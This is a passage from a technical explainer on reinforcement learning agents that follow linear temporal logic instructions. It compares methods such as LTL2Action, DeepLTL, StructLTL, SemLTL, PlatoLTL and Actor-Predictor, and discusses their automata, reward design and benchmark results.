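Such a policy must take as input a description of the automaton state that means the same thing for every formula. The state's number won't work, because q3 is the trap in the flag automaton but could be the accepting state in another.

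### Rewriting the formula during the run

*LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the remaining formula as this description. After each step, the program uses the new label to rewrite the formula, following the same kind of rules that produced the flag automaton. For example, F (red ∧ F green) becomes F green when the agent steps onto a red square. A neural network then converts the rewritten formula's syntax tree into numbers for the policy.

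The agent receives a reward of 1 when the formula becomes "true" and −1 when it becomes "false", and the episode ends in either case. "False" thus serves as the trap state, although the program never builds an automaton. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that a policy that depends only on the current state and the remaining formula can do as well as one that uses the whole history.

The policy needs the entire remaining formula, not just the next goal. For example, an agent may have to choose between two rooms whose doors lock behind it. One room contains a blue square and a red square, and the other contains a blue square and a green square. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green", with equal probability. A policy that receives only the next goal, blue, has no basis for choosing a room, so it gets trapped in the wrong one half the time. With the full formula, it can choose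 the right room.

Rewriting works less well for formulas that never become "true" or "false". It never changes G F dock, so the agent gets no reward for returning to the dock. It also leaves the contradictory formula F red ∧ G ¬red unchanged until the agent touches red, so the rewriting rules alone are not enough to identify every trap state.

### Labels to reach and labels to avoid

Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, returned to automata, which let them include endless tasks. Given a new formula, their program builds a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and then does the following:

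1. It lists the paths from the current automaton state to a loop that contains an accepting state.
2. It converts each path into a sequence of labels to reach and labels to avoid.
3. It estimates the value of each sequence from the agent's current position and chooses the best.
4. The policy follows that sequence until the automaton changes state, and the program starts again from step 1.

For the step from $q_i$ to $q_{i+1}$ on a path, the two sets of labels are

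$$A_i^+ = \{\ell : \delta(q_i,\ell) = q_{i+1}\}, \qquad A_i^- = \{\ell : \delta(q_i,\ell) \notin \{q_i, q_{i+1}\}\}.$$

Labels that leave the automaton in $q_i$ belong to neither set. Using the four labels that occur on the flag grid, the flag automaton gives two sequences:

| Path | First reach | While avoiding | Then reach | While avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 → q_b → q4 | {o} | {b}, {y} | {b} | {y} |
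| q0 → q_o → q4 | {b} | {o}, {y} | {o} | {y} |

After that, the automaton stays in q4 whatever the robot does. The trap state q3 is on neither path. It affects the policy only through the label {y}, which is in every avoid set until the robot has both flags.

The first avoid set of the orange-first path also contains {b} because collecting the blue flag first puts the robot on the other path, even though this does no harm. Jackermeier and Abate found that avoiding every departure from the chosen path could restrict the policy too much. They therefore keep a label in the avoid set only if it would reduce the estimated value by at least a threshold λ, which they set to 0.4. Suppose the orange-first sequence has a value of 0.6, and the best sequence after collecting the blue flag has a value of 0.5. The loss is only 0.1, so the program removes {b} from the avoid set.

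For the label {y}, there is nothing to compare because no sequence leads from q3 to acceptance. By the usual convention, the maximum over an empty set is minus infinity, which keeps {y} in the avoid set. A program that used 0 instead would remove {y} whenever the current sequence had a value below 0.4, which can happen even with a perfect policy. With the discount factor of 0.94 that the researchers used on a grid of letters, a sequence that is certain to succeed in 20 steps has a value of only 0.94¹⁹ ≈ 0.31.

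### Training without formulas

DeepLTL's policy takes a sequence of reach and avoid sets as input, not a formula. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a random sequence. The agent gets a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for producing a label it should avoid, and both end the episode. The sequences start short and become harder as the agent improves. The network first encodes each set of labels and then processes the sequence from last to first, so that the next step has the most influence on the action.

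The penalty of −1 makes some gambles unattractive. Earlier, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 preferred a 5-step route that failed half the time to a safe route of 100 steps. If both outcomes of the short route come on the fifth step, its expected return is now 0, so the safe route is always better. But if the short route succeeds 60% of the time, its return is $0.2\,\gamma^4$, and the answer depends on the discount factor:

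| γ | Safe route | Short route, 40% risk of violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 0.94 | 0.002 | 0.16 |

The researchers used the first value for a navigating robot and the second on the letter grid, where routes are much shorter than 100 steps. They discount every step because they want policies that satisfy the formula quickly, even if this somewhat lowers the probability of satisfying it. For users who care only about that probability, they describe, but did not test, a variant that discounts only visits to accepting states.

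### Results on unseen formulas

Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL in three environments: a 7 × 7 grid of letters, a robot moving among coloured zones, and a plane with overlapping regions. They compared it with LTL2Action and with GCRL-LTL, which plans a route through the automaton and pursues one goal at a time. On 16 formulas that can be satisfied in finite time, DeepLTL's success rates ranged from 86% to 100%. The other two methods matched it on a few formulas but failed almost every time on others.

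The policy also handled tasks longer than those it had trained on. On the letter grid, the longest training sequences had three steps. DeepLTL succeeded in 98% of runs when it had to reach 12 letters in order, and in 95% when it had to reach six letters and avoid a different letter before each one. LTL2Action succeeded in 13% of runs on the second task.

A task with a large automaton was not necessarily hard. DeepLTL succeeded in 98% of runs with a formula whose automaton has 656 states, but in only 82% with ¬(a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e) U (f ∧ F g). The second formula is short, but every letter occurs twice on the grid, so the agent has to avoid ten of the 49 cells until it reaches an f.

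In a test of planning around a forbidden region, the robot had to reach a green or yellow zone without touching blue, and also visit magenta. The researchers arranged the zones so that yellow was the safer choice. DeepLTL succeeded in 79.6% of runs, LTL2Action in 50.2% and GCRL-LTL in 9.2%. GCRL-LTL tended to choose green because it ignored the blue zones while planning and accounted for them only once the robot was moving. The success rates don't distinguish between runs that failed because the robot touched blue and runs that failed because it ran out of time.

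### Conditions instead of lists of labels

If several propositions can be true at once, the sets of labels become large. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) replaces each set with a short logical condition. With four propositions, for example, the labels {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d} become *a ∧ ¬c*. The network, StructLTL, builds its representation of the condition from those of *a* and *c*, so it can interpret combinations it has not seen before.

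StructLTL also changes the avoid sets, which contain only labels that lead to a trap state or back to an earlier state on the path. A label that leads to a trap state therefore stays in the avoid set no matter how low the current plan's estimated value is.

One test world was a warehouse where the robot carried crates and vases between regions. After training on combinations of at most two propositions, StructLTL succeeded in 77% to 97% of runs on six tasks that required three at once, such as holding a crate and a vase in region A. DeepLTL succeeded in 4% to 78% of runs on the same tasks. On a broader set of 18 finite tasks in two worlds, StructLTL succeeded in 80% to 99% of runs and DeepLTL in 52% to 99%.

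Jackermeier and colleagues also measured violations separately during training, on the formulas that can be violated. StructLTL generally had a lower violation rate than the other methods. The task of visiting zones of four colours in any order cannot be violated, because its automaton has no trap state. StructLTL succeeded in 92% of runs on this task. In the other 8%, the robot either failed to visit every colour in time or hit a wall, which ends the episode.

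### Zones that disappear

In the world with coloured zones, Jackermeier and colleagues added a dead end that does not appear in the automaton. The robot's first visit to a purple zone removes every green zone for the rest of the episode, so a robot that visits purple first can never complete the task F purple ∧ F green. The table gives success rates for four such tasks. The GenZ-LTL method gives the policy one sub-goal at a time.

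| Formula | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| F purple ∧ F green | 51% | 90% | 95% |
| F ((purple ∨ red) ∧ F green) | 49% | 77% | 95% |
| (¬red U (yellow ∧ F green)) ∧ F purple | 25% | 58% | 84% |
| F purple ∧ F (red ∧ F (yellow ∧ (¬red U green))) | 13% | 47% | 81% |

GenZ-LTL does about as well on the first two tasks as a robot that picks its first zone at random. DeepLTL and StructLTL can do better because their value estimates come from experience. During training, a sequence with purple before green never earns a reward, so its estimated value falls and the program chooses another. The agent can learn about the dead end this way only if training includes enough sequences with both colours.

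### Building only the states the agent visits

DeepLTL must build the whole automaton and list its accepting paths before the agent can act. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* avoids both steps. Its method, SemLTL, creates an automaton state only when the agent reaches it and describes the state by its remaining formula. For endless tasks, SemLTL keeps a second formula. With G F dock, for example, the remaining formula never changes, so SemLTL also tracks F dock. Each time F dock becomes "true", SemLTL records an accepting visit and resets the second formula to F dock.

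To describe progress, SemLTL uses a number called trueness. The program replaces each temporal subformula with an independent true-or-false variable and calculates the fraction of assignments that make the whole formula true. For the short version of the flag formula, ((¬y) U o) ∧ ((¬y) U b), there are two variables and both have to be true, so the trueness is 0.25. The policy receives the change that each label would cause:

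| Remaining formula | Trueness | Change on {o} | Change on {b} | Change on {y} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flags | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Blue flag only | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

A fall in trueness to zero lets the policy identify a trap state one step ahead. However, the size of the fall can be misleading. If the robot has to collect ten flags, trueness starts at 1/1,024, so touching yellow reduces it by less than 0.001. SemLTL also gives the policy rescaled versions of these changes, which make small differences easier to distinguish. Trueness does not account for contradictions between subformulas. F red ∧ G ¬red has a trueness of 0.25, the same as the flag task, even though no run can satisfy it.

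In one family of tasks on the letter grid, the automata had an average of 1,072 states. SemLTL created about seven of those states per run and succeeded 91% of the time. LTL2Action succeeded 12% of the time, and DeepLTL produced no action within ten minutes. DeepLTL also ran out of time on smaller automata, with an average of 233 states, although it had handled the 656-state automaton, so the number of paths seems to matter more than the number of states. On similarly large tasks in the world with coloured zones, SemLTL succeeded 79% of the time and LTL2Action 39%.

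### Positions as part of the formula

For a robot arm, "the gripper is at position (x, y, z)" is a different proposition for every position. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) treats all these propositions as instances of one condition and feeds the coordinates into the network that represents the goal. The policy can then handle positions it has not trained on. The method builds on StructLTL.

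They also add potential-based shaping, so that the agent gets some guidance before it completes its first sub-goal. The potential is

$$\Phi = r_{\text{reach}}\;\rho(\text{reach}) - r_{\text{avoid}}\;\rho(\text{avoid}),$$

where each ρ is a robustness value scaled to lie between −1 and 1. As the robot approaches a forbidden zone, ρ(avoid) rises towards 0 and the potential falls, so the agent is already losing reward before it enters. In Li and Belta's reward, the penalty had no effect until the robot was inside. And because this is potential-based shaping, a crude measure of distance can slow learning but does not change the best policy.

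As Grześ recommended, they set the potential to 0 when an episode ends. As a result, entering a forbidden zone may look less serious than it is to an agent that has not yet learned accurate values, as in the example with the coffee and the decorations. Suppose both weights are 1, ρ(reach) is −0.8 and ρ(avoid) is almost 0, so the potential is about −0.8. If the robot enters the zone, it gets the usual penalty of −1 but gains about 0.8 from the shaping, for a total of about −0.2.

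Cloete and colleagues tested four simulated worlds, with 512 test episodes per task and ten training runs:

| World | Success rates on finite tasks |
|---|---|
| Four-legged robot among coloured zones | 94.9% to 99.7% without shaping |
| Grid with radiation | 85.5% to 99.9% without shaping |
| Two drones | 84.4% to 96.2% with shaping |
| Robot arm with cubes | 75.7% to 97.1% with shaping, near zero without |

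The arm must hold the right cube and bring it to a given position and orientation, which almost never happens by chance. Taking the smallest robustness value, as Li and Belta did for "and", would draw the gripper to a point between the cube and its destination. The designer therefore marks "holding the cube" as a condition that persists while the arm moves, and the shaping rewards the grasp first. All these methods assume that the program receives correct labels.

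### Learning the automaton's memory

The method in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* uses no automaton and trains a separate agent for each task. A neural network called the predictor takes the history of the run so far and estimates the probability that the agent will complete the task. The predictor's last layer before this estimate produces a list of numbers, called features. A second network, the actor, uses these features and the current state of the world to choose an action.

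After a training run, the program cuts the run at a random step and records whether the agent completed the task after that point. These records train the predictor. To train the actor, the program compares the rewards of whole runs and weights high rewards exponentially more, because successful runs are rare at first.

The method's theorem concerns an unknown deterministic automaton that would track the task. It makes two assumptions:

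- The predictor's estimate is always within ε of the true probability of success under the policy that generated the data.
- In any given state of the world, two different automaton states have probabilities of success that differ by more than 4ε.

If two histories end in the same world state and the same automaton state, their true probabilities are equal, so the two estimates differ by at most 2ε. If they end in the same world state but different automaton states, the estimates differ by more than 4ε − 2ε = 2ε. We can therefore tell from the estimates whether the automaton states are the same. This means that some policy that uses only the current world state and the predictor's features is as good as the best policy with access to the entire history. The theorem does not guarantee that training finds such a policy.

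In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to keep visiting blue and purple landmarks, go to yellow after any visit to orange, stay away from red, and avoid a second robot. Actor-Predictor averaged a reward of 0.091. CyclER and LCER, which both received the automaton state, averaged 0.072 and 0.057 and varied much more across their five training runs. Actor-Predictor learned the slowest of the three because it had neither the automaton state nor any intermediate rewards.

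The second test was a task that no finite automaton can express. On a 10 × 10 grid, the agent had to complete errand *a* some number of times and then errand *b* exactly as many times. An automaton with a fixed number of states eventually reaches the same state after two different numbers of *a*'s, so its state no longer determines how many *b*'s should follow. A 400-step episode limits the count, so the researchers could give CyclER an automaton that counts to 15, which has 137 states. CyclER learned to do each errand twice. Actor-Predictor did each errand nine times in four of its five training runs, but only once in the fifth.

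A simple classifier could recover the true automaton state from the predictor's internal state with 99.6% accuracy for the four-legged robot and 94% for the counting task. With two other common network types as the predictor, however, the agents mostly failed to complete even one *a* and one *b*.

The features were also somewhat useful for another formula. The researchers trained a predictor on one task for the four-legged robot, froze it, and trained a new actor on a related task. The new actor reached an average reward of 0.098, compared with 0.108 when they trained both networks from scratch on the new task.

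### When every state looks like a trap

The assumption that automaton states differ in their probability of success can fail for a good policy as well as a bad one. Suppose the flag robot is halfway between the two flags on a symmetrical map. In q_b it still needs the blue flag, and in q_o it needs the orange one. The correct moves are opposite, but the chance of success and the predicted probability are the same in both states. The features may still differ, since there are many of them, but the theorem no longer guarantees that they do.

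Early in training, the assumption is likely to fail almost everywhere. Take a predictor with an error of up to 0.01, so that the theorem requires differences above 0.04, and suppose the flag robot has these chances of success from one cell:

| Automaton state | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| q0: both flags missing | 0.001 | 0.60 |
| q_b: blue flag missing | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| q3: trap | 0 | 0 |

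The early differences are so small that the predictor may give all three states the same estimate, close to zero. An estimate of zero is correct in q3 for every policy, but in the other two states it reflects only how badly the agent currently behaves. The actor needs to tell these states apart to improve, but the predictor cannot reliably separate them until the actor has improved.

More data would reduce the predictor's error, but successful runs are scarce at this stage. If each run from the start succeeds with probability 0.001, about 60% of batches of 512 runs contain no success. If success is the only source of reward, every run in such a batch has the same reward, so the actor has nothing to learn from either. A compiled automaton would distinguish q0, q_b and q3 from the first step, even if the agent had never completed the task.
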